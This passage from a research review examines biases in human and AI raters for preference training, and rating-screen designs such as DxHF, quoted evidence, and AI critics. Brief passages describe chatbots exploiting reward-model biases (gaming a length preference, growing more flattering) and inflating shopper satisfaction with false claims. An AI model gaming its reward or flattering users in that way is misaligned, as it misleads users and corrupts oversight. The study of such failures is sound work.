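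The raters' dislike of jargon fits the ease explanation better than the result of Hosking and colleagues' experiment, in which an instruction to write in a complex, expert style slightly raised scores. The results may differ because Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to keep the content fixed, so their jargon made an answer harder to read without making it more expert. They also required raters to justify each choice in writing, which may have made the raters less willing to reward an impressive tone. But preferring plain words to needless jargon is also good judgement, and nobody measured whether this preference led the raters to accept errors.

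If raters disliked these features, the reward models must have learned to favor them from another source. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the models' training data. When only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time, and when only one was a list, the list won 65.5% of the time. In ordinary answers, jargon may often come with real expertise, so raters could be rewarding the expertise while the reward model learns to reward the jargon. In that case, more careful raters would not remove the bias, because they would still choose the expert answers.

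Reward models' tendency to give hedged answers lower scores looks more like a human bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When the hedge was on the right answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%.

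Preferring a direct answer to a hedged one is reasonable only when the direct answer is right. Raters in the datasets that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined also chose hedged texts slightly less often than plain ones. The reward models may have learned this preference from people, although Fein and colleagues did not trace it to the training data.

### Correcting one bias can create another

Developers can try to remove such biases after collecting the labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. The reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the models did about as well as before on a general test. The improvement was mostly on jargon and vagueness. The improvement on length was too small to distinguish from chance, and disagreement rose slightly on structure and flattery.

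Fein and colleagues found signs of overcorrection in newer reward models, whose developers had selected training data to remove a preference for length. On grade-school maths questions, several of these models were less likely to choose a right answer over a wrong one when the right answer was long. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes the general point that when one bias is corrected, training can push a model to exploit another instead. It describes earlier work in which a chatbot that learned to exploit a reward model's preference for long answers also became more flattering, and vice versa.

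Fein and colleagues had more success with a correction inside the reward model. They compared its internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, found the direction in which the activity differed, and removed the component along that direction before the model calculated a score. Afterwards, the models scored direct answers higher on questions they could already judge correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. This is close to ideal, because hedging then raises the score only when there is reason for doubt. The same method worked for length but not for sycophancy, which seems to involve more than one simple direction. Nobody has shown that it works for fluency, and it would require examples that differ only in fluency.

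### Inconsistent raters and stressed raters

A shared bias is hard to see from how much raters disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues, whose filtering of inconsistent raters changed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm, also compared each rater's scores for differently worded versions of the same request. Two of their examples show the difference between error that cancels out and error that doesn't:

- For a pair of requests about finding weaknesses in software, 22.2% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average scores were almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual differences cancelled out.
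- For a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, a similar share of raters (24.2%) gave scores that far apart. But the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording had shifted raters as a group.

A developer who looked only at how often raters contradicted themselves would think the two pairs had the same problem. The second pair may not be exactly equivalent, because one version mentions ignoring alarms and the other suppressing automatic shutdown, but the example still shows why averages matter.

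The inconsistent raters were also more lenient, so removing them makes the labels stricter. This improves the labels only if the stricter verdicts are right. Some verdicts may also have changed because the samples were small. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters. The majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when they kept only the more consistent raters, but it also changed on 11 when they kept only the less consistent ones. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

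Filtering out inconsistent raters could worsen the bias toward fluent answers, because a rater who always chooses the smoother answer is perfectly consistent, while one who checks only some answers for errors will look unreliable.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions could also push many raters in the same direction. For example, raters under sustained stress from reading disturbing material may prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a fifth of labels came from stressed raters, and stress made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive reply, an even split would become 53% to 47% in its favor. With λ = 0.1, training would then multiply the odds of the supportive reply by about 3.3.

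This hypothesis is still untested, and its inputs are invented. The evidence that annotators are under such stress comes mainly from content moderation. The most direct test would need companies' private records of what each rater had seen. The proposal concerns distress rather than cognitive load, but tired or overloaded raters would cause the same problem if their ratings were all biased in the same direction.

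### AI judges and fluent reasoning

AI judges that replace human raters don't get tired or bored, but fluent reasoning might still sway them. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. Several AI judges then decided whether each answer was correct, with or without seeing the model's reasoning. The table converts the published results for four judges into shares of the wrong and right answers. The last column averages each judge's accuracy on wrong answers and on right answers, so a judge that accepted everything would score 50%.

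| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Average accuracy, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 67% → 55% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 79% → 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 73% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 81% → 74% |

The weak judge accepted answers much more readily when it saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use reasoning as evidence, but these figures support that only for DeepSeek-V3.1, and only slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected more answers, both right and wrong. Its accuracy still rose from 75.8% to 84.0% because most of the answers were wrong.

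When DeepSeek-V3.1, a better writer than Qwen3-8B, wrote the answers, all the judges accepted more of the wrong ones after seeing its reasoning, despite their suspicion. This matters because companies now train chatbots that write much better than Qwen3-8B, although current judges are also stronger than the ones in this experiment.

To test fluency, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, into Qwen3-8B's reasoning. When the statements came at the start, the share of answers GPT-4o accepted fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and the share DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted fell from 24.4% to 1.0%. But 44.8% of the answers were right, so DeepSeek-V3.1 must have rejected nearly all the right ones. As with the hard-to-read fonts, making the text worse did not improve judgement. The test is also weak evidence about ease of reading, because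 each inserted sentence was easy to read and only the overall coherence suffered.

Predictable wording is probably closer to ease of reading. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier work suggesting that AI judges favour text they find predictable, which might lead them to choose a familiar answer over a correct one.

Confidence seems to sway AI reviewers more than polish does. In the experiment with rewritten research papers, *Style over Substance?* also compared versions with richer and plainer vocabulary. The effects of vocabulary were much smaller than those of confidence and varied between models. But the comparison is uneven, because the low-confidence versions had about nine times as many hedges as the originals (13.6 against 1.5 per 1,000 words), while the two vocabulary versions differed by only about 10% on a measure of lexical variety. Such a small change in vocabulary might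 have a small effect even if AI reviewers were very sensitive to vocabulary.

### Different biases from people, but shared ones

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared six AI judges with people on two existing sets of ratings, one of them from Chatbot Arena. In both sets, people favoured longer answers more than the AI judges did. On Chatbot Arena, people also gave more weight to creative and engaging writing, and AI judges gave more weight to bold text.

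The result for length seems to contradict Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose AI judges favored longer answers more than people did. Both results may be right, because that study lengthened answers without adding content, whereas longer answers on Chatbot Arena often contain more information. People might value the extra content and dislike padding, while AI judges respond less to the difference. Neither study tested this explanation, and Maia Polo and colleagues only observed existing answers, so another feature of longer answers could explain their result.

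Their comparison shows where AI judges differ from people, but it doesn't establish which is right. An AI judge that gives less weight to engaging prose could be less swayed by style, or it could be missing something that users value. On technical questions, where accuracy probably matters most, the researchers found no significant differences between people and AI judges, but the sample was small.

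The AI judges also differed from human raters in many of the same ways, which Maia Polo and colleagues attribute to similar training data and methods. A panel of such judges would therefore not cancel out their shared mistakes.

A developer can cheaply give AI judges more time and let them look things up, which is a potential advantage over hurried raters. Tu and colleagues did not test this. Their judges had to give a verdict without working through the problem first, so the experiment shows how AI judges react to fluent reasoning when they are also rushed.

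## A rating screen that splits answers into claims

Developers can use a model to make raters' job easier instead of replacing them with AI judges. For *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a rating screen that lists the claims in two answers side by side and links the ones that correspond. They argue that raters struggle to compare long texts in their heads, which is the overload version of the cognitive load account. With the screen, raters' choices matched earlier human preferences slightly more often, but the study did not test whether raters noticed more factual errors.

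### From two texts to two lists

Most rating screens show plain text. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes two well-known ones. Anthropic's screen for collecting its HH-RLHF data put two answers side by side, and OpenAI's screen for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, listed four to nine answers for ranking. Raters had to find the differences themselves on both screens.

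DxHF also starts with two plain texts. If the rater clicks "decompose", it adds the lists, which it produces in three steps:

1. GPT-4o breaks each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information each, mostly in the original words.
2. A second model scores each claim's relevance to the question from 0 to 1, and the screen prints less relevant claims in lighter grey.
3. The screen links claims with similar meanings across the two answers and labels each link with a keyword.

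Pointing at a claim or keyword highlights the linked claims. The rater can also sort the claims by relevance, or fold the lists away and read only the full answers. For the two answers about planets, the lists might look like this:

| Claims in answer A | Keyword | Claims in answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury is the hottest planet | Hottest planet | Venus is probably the hottest planet |
| Mercury orbits closest to the Sun | Distance from the Sun | Mercury is nearer the Sun |
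| | | A dense carbon dioxide atmosphere traps heat on Venus |
| | | The surface of Venus is around 460 °C |
| | | This is above Mercury's daytime peak |

The contradiction is now in the first row, where a rater can hardly miss it. But the screen doesn't show which claim is true. The shading depends on relevance, so the false claim "Mercury is the hottest planet" would probably appear in dark type.

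Splitting Answer A into two claims also removes the word "because", so neither claim contains the answer's mistaken assumption that the planet closest to the Sun must be the hottest. One of the sample splits the researchers gave GPT-4o drops "That's why" in the same way.

### When splitting a judgement helps

The design rests on an old idea from research on judgement. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly assigned 151 people to answer problems either directly or in parts. Those who worked in parts made better judgements, especially on problems they knew little about.

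Later work narrowed this claim. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) studied estimates that people make by multiplying several smaller ones. To estimate a country's annual spending on shoes, for example, someone could multiply its population by the number of pairs each person buys and the average price. In a reanalysis of earlier studies, this method improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, but not on six others.

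Applying these results to rating is a stretch, because multiplication turns the smaller estimates into an answer, whereas a rater has no formula for turning seven claims into a choice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a more general condition, that splitting a task helps as long as people can judge each part more easily than the whole. A claim about the temperature of Venus meets this condition if the rater is willing to look it up. For a rater who won't check anything, a false claim may be just as convincing in a list as in a paragraph.

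The kind of task matters too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a model split difficult questions into subtasks for people to work on. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on *QuALITY*, the story questions that Wen and colleagues used, but did not rise on three tests of detecting deception. The samples were small, but the failure is easy to understand, because people won't answer the important question if no subtask covers it. In a conversation about gardening, for instance, the model produced subtasks about the gardening advice and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

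### A small gain for 18 seconds

Before testing people, Shi and colleagues simulated raters on 50 pairs of answers. GPT-4o scored the helpfulness of either the full answers or their claims. The Bradley–Terry formula then converted the difference in scores, multiplied by a number β, into choices. A low β represents an erratic rater. When β was below 2, splitting the answers always beat using the full text. This may be an artefact, because the paper describes a claim-based score as an average but its formula adds the claims' scores together. If answer A scores 0.8, answer B scores 0.7 and β is 1, the simulated rater chooses A 52% of the time. If each answer has ten claims with those averages, the totals are 8 and 7, and the rater chooses A 73% of the time, even though the claims were judged no more accurately.

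The study with people is more informative. Shi and colleagues recruited 160 native English speakers, who each made five comparisons on a plain screen and five with DxHF. They chose the more helpful answer and rated their certainty from 1 to 5. Their choices matched the reference labels 61.6% of the time on the plain screen and 66.3% with DxHF (p = .029). DxHF took 18 seconds longer on average.

This is only about one extra match in every 21 comparisons, but it might still be worth the extra time. If people's errors were independent, the majority choice of three people using the plain screen would match the labels about 67% of the time. DxHF came close to that with one person spending 18 seconds longer than on the plain screen.

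The researchers also report a larger gain of 6.4 points among less certain participants. But that group included 138 of the 160 people, everyone except those who gave the highest certainty rating. Since the overall gain was 4.7 points, the other 22 must have done about 6 points worse with DxHF. That is a difference of six or seven choices out of 110, which could be chance. Or the extra material may have distracted people who already had a clear preference, as some participants did complain of distraction.

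A bigger weakness is that the study used only ten pairs of answers. A gain of 47 points on one pair and none on the other nine would produce the same average, so the result may not hold for other questions. The extra time could also explain some of the gain, because users of the plain screen didn't get an extra 18 seconds. In Parrish and colleagues' pilot, doubling a one-minute limit made virtually no difference, which suggests that time alone wouldn't have helped much.

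In a follow-up, 36 people made three comparisons with each of three versions of DxHF.

| Version | Agreement with the labels | Matches out of 108 | Usefulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DxHF | 66.7% | 72 | 4.31 |
| Without links | 65.7% | 71 | 3.94 |
| Without relevance shading | 63.0% | 68 | 3.81 |

The versions differ by at most four matches, which could easily be chance, and Shi and colleagues report a statistical test only for the usefulness ratings (p = .02). All three versions split the answers into claims, so comparing them can't show whether splitting helps. The usefulness ratings don't settle that question either, because in Palod and colleagues' experiment people most often found the one-sided argument helpful, although it did not lead to the best judgements.

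### Past preferences as the standard of accuracy

Shi and colleagues call feedback accurate when it matches the reference labels, but those labels are themselves human preferences. They come from HH-RLHF, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A crowdworker chatting with a model saw two possible replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful", but did not expect them to check many facts. Workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, though they could have found this out with a single click.

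Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which is between the scores for the two screens. People who repeated their own comparisons for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed with themselves only 68.0% of the time, so 66.3% may be close to the highest score we could expect on this measure.

Other researchers have found many doubtful labels in the same dataset. For *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024), three members of the research team relabelled 160 pairs. Their majority verdict contradicted the original label in 25% of cases, and in another 25% they considered both answers bad, often because both contained misinformation or irrelevant material. They agreed with one another only moderately, so their verdicts aren't a perfect standard either. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that reversing the 25% of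 labels that a model scored as wrong raised the chatbot's win rate against the version without preference training from 51.0% to 55.7%.

Errors in the labels could make DxHF look either worse or better than it is. Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, and a rater picks the better answer with probability *q*. Then:

agreement = 0.75*q* + 0.25(1 − *q*)

Even a perfect rater would match only 75% of the labels. The rise from 61.6% to 66.3% would mean that *q* rose from about 73% to 83%, so the true gain would be twice the measured one.

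Now suppose the errors aren't random, and in two of the ten pairs the crowdworkers chose a fluent but false answer. A rater who notices that both answers are false matches eight of the crowdworkers' labels, while one who is fooled by both matches all ten. If accuracy is measured by agreement with these labels, a screen that made raters more likely to miss fluent errors would appear to make them more accurate.

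Some evidence suggests that HH-RLHF labels favour polished answers with subtle errors. Bai and colleagues' reward model, trained on these labels, scored a polished but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections much higher than a reply that admitted ignorance. Anthropic's researchers wrote the example themselves, and it was unlike the model's training text, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

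Shi and colleagues also excluded some of the most relevant cases. They left out pairs of answers whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, because people may favour longer answers. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the study can't show whether DxHF reduces that bias. They also left out questions that need specialist knowledge, such as how a rock turns into a crystal, where raters are least able to spot a mistake.

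The DxHF study did not measure cognitive load. Some participants said that DxHF spared them from picking out the key points in their heads, but others found it more confusing. The study modestly supports the idea that the screen makes two answers easier to compare, but it provides no direct evidence that raters became less likely to be misled by errors in fluent text.

### What a list of claims can hide

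One participant warned that DxHF users might not "read the text as a whole", and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the screen is poorly suited to judging coherence, tone or style. Judgments of factual accuracy can suffer too, because a text can mislead even when each of its claims is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) presents a test made of book and television summaries that change the overall story while keeping the individual claims correct. A list of claims could hide a false sequence of events, just as it hides the faulty "because" in the answer about Mercury.

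Lists of claims can also draw attention away from omissions. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave AI judges an answer and a correct reference. Splitting the answer into claims worked well on questions about common misconceptions, and significantly better than an overall judgement for two of the judges. It worked worse when the verdict depended on whether the answer was complete. On one of those tests, splitting the reference instead and checking whether the answer covered each point raised accuracy by 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points over an overall judgement. DxHF can reveal an omission if the other answer includes the missing point, but without a correct reference, it can't reveal what both answers leave out.

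The models behind the screen could also add their own bias. There is no single right way to split a text. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), people and models divided German administrative documents into separate facts, and their agreement varied widely despite detailed guidelines. In DxHF, the relevance model's scores probably matter more than how the text is split, because raters may skip the claims it fades. If it gave a low score to the claim about carbon dioxide on Venus, the screen would fade the best reason to doubt Answer A. Raters can still read the full text, but they have less reason to when the screen helps them skim. If every rater sees the same shading, the errors it causes won't cancel out across raters.

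A small average gain can hide this kind of harm. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), people judged questions with known answers. One form of help split each question into subtasks, usually with a model's answers already filled in. The majority verdict of three people was right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% of the time without help. But on questions the model got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers caution that the comparison doesn't establish cause and effect. DxHF doesn't suggest answers, so it may not make people defer to a model in the same way. Its 4.7-point gain could still combine improvements on some questions with losses on others.

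Splitting could also help raters catch fluent mistakes, because a list of short claims removes much of the smooth phrasing and confident tone that might sway them. If GPT-4o dropped the "probably" from Answer B, the claims about Mercury and Venus would sound equally sure. That would remove a misleading cue here, but raters would lose useful information whenever a hedged claim really is doubtful.

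### The missing experiment

Researchers could test whether DxHF helps raters catch errors in fluent text by using the same screen with planted factual errors and an independent answer key. Each pair would contain a correct answer and one with a single false claim. The two should be equally long so that raters can't choose by length. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had annotators compare legal answers built to known levels of quality. They preferred the better answer 66.9% of the time, but the better answers were usually longer, and length was associated with about two thirds of their preference above chance.

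Researchers would randomly assign raters to DxHF, the plain screen, or the plain screen with a longer minimum reading time. They would write each false answer in smooth and clumsy versions, and in confident and hedged ones. Raters would say which answer they preferred and, separately, which claims they believed were false, then fill in a questionnaire on cognitive load. Some answers should connect two true claims incorrectly, and in some pairs both answers should make the same mistake. The original study's 800 choices per screen would be enough to detect a ten-point difference in the false positive rate if they covered many more than ten pairs of answers.

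If DxHF keeps raters from being misled by fluent mistakes, smooth wording should lead them to choose false answers less often on its screen than on the plain one. If it only makes answers easier to compare, raters should catch more errors that the other answer contradicts, but no more errors that both answers share.

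## Rating screens that ask for marks, corrections or evidence

A list of claims makes two answers easier to compare, but a rater who doesn't know which planet is hottest still has to find out. Other designs ask raters to mark passages, correct words, or supply evidence and criticism. Whether these designs help with factual errors depends largely on which kind of effort they change.

None of the designs in the table makes the text harder to read. Doing so would give the rater no new information, and hard-to-read fonts did not improve reasoning. Checking is easier when the rater needs less time or knowledge to find out whether a claim is true, for example because a quotation about the temperature of Venus appears beside it. A screen can also change the effort of reporting a verdict, which may discourage some verdicts more than others.

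| Design | What it changes for the rater | Did a test measure factual errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Marking passages | Adds reporting work | No |
| Correcting word by word | Adds reporting work but saves rereading | Not separately |
| Supplying the right value | Makes rejection more work than acceptance | Yes |
| Quoted evidence | Makes checking cheaper | Yes |
| A count of verified claims | Offers a substitute for checking | Yes, with counts that were always right |
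| AI critiques | Make checking cheaper when they are right | Yes, mainly in computer code |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's view | Adds independent thought | Not for preference labels |
| Seeing consequences first | Makes checking cheaper if the consequences expose the error | Indirectly, through bad purchases |
| Written rules | Set priorities and may allow searches | No |

### Marking good and bad passages

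In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had four annotators highlight passages they liked or disliked in pairs of long answers. The annotators ticked reasons for each highlight and also chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for just choosing the better answer.

The extra 36 seconds seems too short for the extra work. Annotators marked about five passages in each answer and ticked nearly four reasons per passage, or about ten highlights and forty ticks per pair. Marking must have taken up some of the time they would otherwise have spent deciding. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that people already have to work out their reasons when they simply choose an answer, so recording them adds little.

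The marks could help a developer separate complaints about facts from complaints about style, because "factually wrong" and "too wordy" have separate boxes. But they don't help the annotator discover that a claim is false. Someone who believes that Mercury is the hottest planet could highlight that claim as a passage they like and tick the box for a useful fact. The study did not measure whether marking helped people find errors.

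The annotators showed negligible agreement on the exact passages and reasons. Nobody had asked them to mark every fault, so they may not have disagreed much, but a developer can't assume that an unmarked sentence is true.

The marks did help train a model that people preferred. A model rewrote the disliked passages one at a time and was trained with each new version labelled as better than the old one. Based on its scores, it would beat a model trained on plain choices in about 73% of comparisons, although the 95% interval is roughly 51% to 81%. The judges were again stating preferences, so the improvement may have been in accuracy, style or both.

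### Correcting an answer word by word

With onPanda (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the rater corrects the answer instead of commenting on it. The rater reads until the first unsuitable word, then picks one of the model's 20 most likely alternatives or types a replacement. The tool deletes everything after that word, and the model continues from there. If a rater changed "Mercury" to "Venus", the model would also write a new explanation, so one correction could remove several related mistakes.

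Three annotators tested onPanda and two other methods on 21 requests to describe images. They rated the workload of each method on six scales from 0 to 10.

| Method | Median time per request | Average workload |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting with onPanda | 330 seconds | 3.1 |
| Ranking four answers | 336 seconds | 5.4 |
| Editing an answer by hand | 681 seconds | 6.8 |

Few studies of rating measure workload, but these averages come from only three people, all employed by the institution that built the tool. The three programs also looked different, so the method may not fully explain the gap. One annotator complained that ranking meant holding "a very long context in mind", which fits the overload explanation.

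Yang and colleagues did not measure factual errors separately, and a lower workload doesn't show that the annotators missed fewer errors. Human evaluators preferred answers made with onPanda to hand-edited ones in 54.8% of pairs, which is close to an even split. When four annotators corrected the same answers independently, two of them placed their first correction at the same point 31% of the time. That is far more often than chance, but people still differ about what needs correcting.

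The tool also colours each word by the probability the model gave it, and one annotator used the colours to decide what to check first. The colours could make slips easier to find, but they might hide popular misconceptions. If a model gave a high probability to "Mercury" when naming the hottest planet, the tool would show that false word in green.

### When rejecting an answer takes more work

A rater who finds nothing to correct can stop early, so correction tools may give people a reason to accept what they see. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 online participants to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Half had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and the others only had to reject it.

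Participants made fewer corrections when they had to supply a figure. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%, p = .028), though a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics showed no difference. The requirement seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them less accurate overall. The abstract mentions only that they accepted more wrong figures.

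The balance depends on how many figures are wrong. The researchers scored seven figures per person, four of them wrong. If *U* is the share of wrong figures that people accept and *O* is the share of right figures that they reject, then:

accuracy = 1 − (4*U* + 3*O*) / 7

A reluctance to object would have lowered accuracy if nearly all the figures had been wrong, but raised it if nearly all had been right, even though people would still have accepted more of the wrong ones.

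The kind of error affected detection far more than the requirement did. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of those that broke the rules about which emissions to count. The rules were on every screen, so looking them up took little effort. Many participants probably did not understand how to apply them, which fits the ability explanation. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

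One possible remedy is to require equal work for either verdict, such as a short reason whether the rater accepts or rejects a claim. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct them. Both ideas are inferences, and neither has been tested on preference labels.

### Quoted evidence and AI verdicts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most direct test of easier checking. Raters judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI checker had searched the web to check each sentence, and the researchers varied how much of its work the raters could see. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the checker was unsure.

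Raters who saw only search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% without help (p = .023). On sentences that the checker had misjudged, the evidence did not detectably lower accuracy (64.0% against 61.5%). This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers.

Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the checker was right but significantly lowered it when the checker was wrong, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Raters could use the quotations to check a claim, but they could simply copy the verdict. Showing them two opposing sets of arguments and verdicts neither helped nor harmed them.

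The benefit of evidence is uncertain. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with the same unassisted group, so one result at p = .023 could easily be due to chance. By a later round, the raters had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference (p = .647), and the version with verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate (p = .004). A screen that helps beginners may therefore make experienced raters less accurate.

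Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people a model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation. On questions where the model was unsure, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points, a non-significant change, where it was wrong. Most of the benefit came from people adopting good suggestions, which doesn't help a developer much if the goal is for people to catch the model's mistakes.

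### A count of verified claims

Reading quotations takes time, so a screen might summarise the evidence instead. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a panel that shows how many claims in a text are verified and lists the sources. Each of the 81 participants rated three short texts, about silk, matcha and quantum computing, from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some of the texts were fluent but fabricated, including one about a Chinese dynasty that never existed.

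| Shown with the text | Average rating of false texts | Average rating of true texts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| A "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| The panel | 3.93 | 8.08 |

Without the banner or panel, participants did not reliably tell the false texts from the true ones. The false texts had a slightly higher average rating, but the difference was not significant (p = .43).

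Participants may still have found one kind of text more believable than the other, because a small study can miss a real difference. A rough 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published figures, runs from 1.7 points higher for false texts to 0.7 points higher for true texts. To show that the ratings were practically equal, the researchers would need to choose a difference small enough to ignore, such as half a point, and show that the whole interval lay within that distance of zero.

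The comparison also confounds truth with topic, because the false texts without a mark were about silk and matcha, while the true one was about quantum computing. Every text was fluent, so the experiment can't show that fluency made the false ones believable. Readers may have believed them because many people don't know which dynasties China had.

The panel produced a gap of 4.15 points between true and false texts, which is very large (1.82 standard deviations). But the researchers had made the panel right every time, so participants only had to follow it. The result shows that people trust such a panel, but it doesn't show that the panel helps them check anything themselves.

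A working version of the panel would often mislead people. Zhang and colleagues tested their automatic score on 200 AI answers, 41 of them wrong. It reached 0.535 for telling right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is partly because popular misconceptions can have plenty of apparent support online. The panel raised the rating of true texts by more than two points, and it might do the same for a false text that it wrongly marked as verified, though nobody has tested this yet.

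### Critiques written by AI

An AI critic can narrow the search for mistakes by pointing to a passage and describing what is wrong with it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to do this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They tested it mainly on code in which contractors had planted subtle bugs.

CriticGPT found far more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Some contractors lacked the necessary knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular code library. Having time was therefore not enough to find the bugs, which again fits the ability explanation.

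CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more complete reviews than those working alone. They removed some of its false alarms, but their reviews still contained more false alarms than those of unaided contractors. Longer critiques included more real bugs but also more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

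In another experiment, they ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, reviewers who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second annotator gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

This is good evidence that raters missed serious faults in real training data, but it doesn't show that critiques quadruple the number they find. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse than average, and some reviewers may have accepted a mistaken criticism. In the other 76%, the reviewers found no problem that serious, so they spent much of their effort on minor points or mistaken criticism.

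Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so these rates are out of date. There seems to be no newer count of false alarms from a critic that assists raters. The closest later evidence is from Jain and colleagues, whose raters became less accurate when they saw a verdict with mistaken reasoning. That result combines false alarms with errors the AI wrongly approved, so it can't show which does more harm.

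### Deciding earlier or later

Raters might rely less on a mistaken critic if they had to make up their own minds first. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that prompting people to do this can reduce over-reliance on AI. The prompts make people think before the AI's view can influence them, without making the text harder to read or facts easier to check.

Ordinary preference rating has no separate AI advice to delay, but a similar screen could ask "Which planet is the hottest?" before showing either answer. A rater who wrote "Venus" would be less likely to accept a smooth sentence about Mercury, but one who wrote "Mercury" might feel confirmed. The approach seems more useful with a critic, because the developer could record votes before and after the critique and count how often it changed a vote for better or worse. Both uses are inferences from research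 on AI advice, not results on preference labels.

Raters can also wait to judge an answer until they know what happened after someone followed it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS*, using a chatbot that advised simulated shoppers. Suppose a shopper wants an 8K television and the chatbot falsely says that one model is 8K. The shopper is pleased immediately after the conversation, but gives a lower rating after buying the television and discovering the mistake.

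When the researchers trained the chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell. Training it on ratings given after a simulated outcome improved both. A rater who sees the outcome learns whether the claim was true without looking anything up, so checking takes almost no effort.

In ordinary feedback, a chatbot can raise its rating by making the shopper too optimistic. Liang and colleagues simulate what happens next without using the conversation, so the chatbot's claims can't change the simulated outcome. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because although its errors still add noise or bias, the chatbot can't create them by overpraising the product.

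An AI model supplied the preference labels for this training, so the main results show how delayed feedback affects a chatbot but don't measure how well human raters use it. The researchers also report better decisions and higher satisfaction in a study with people. The method suits advice that leads to a visible result. It is less suited to factual errors such as "Mercury is the hottest planet", because believing them has no visible consequence.

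### Written rules for raters

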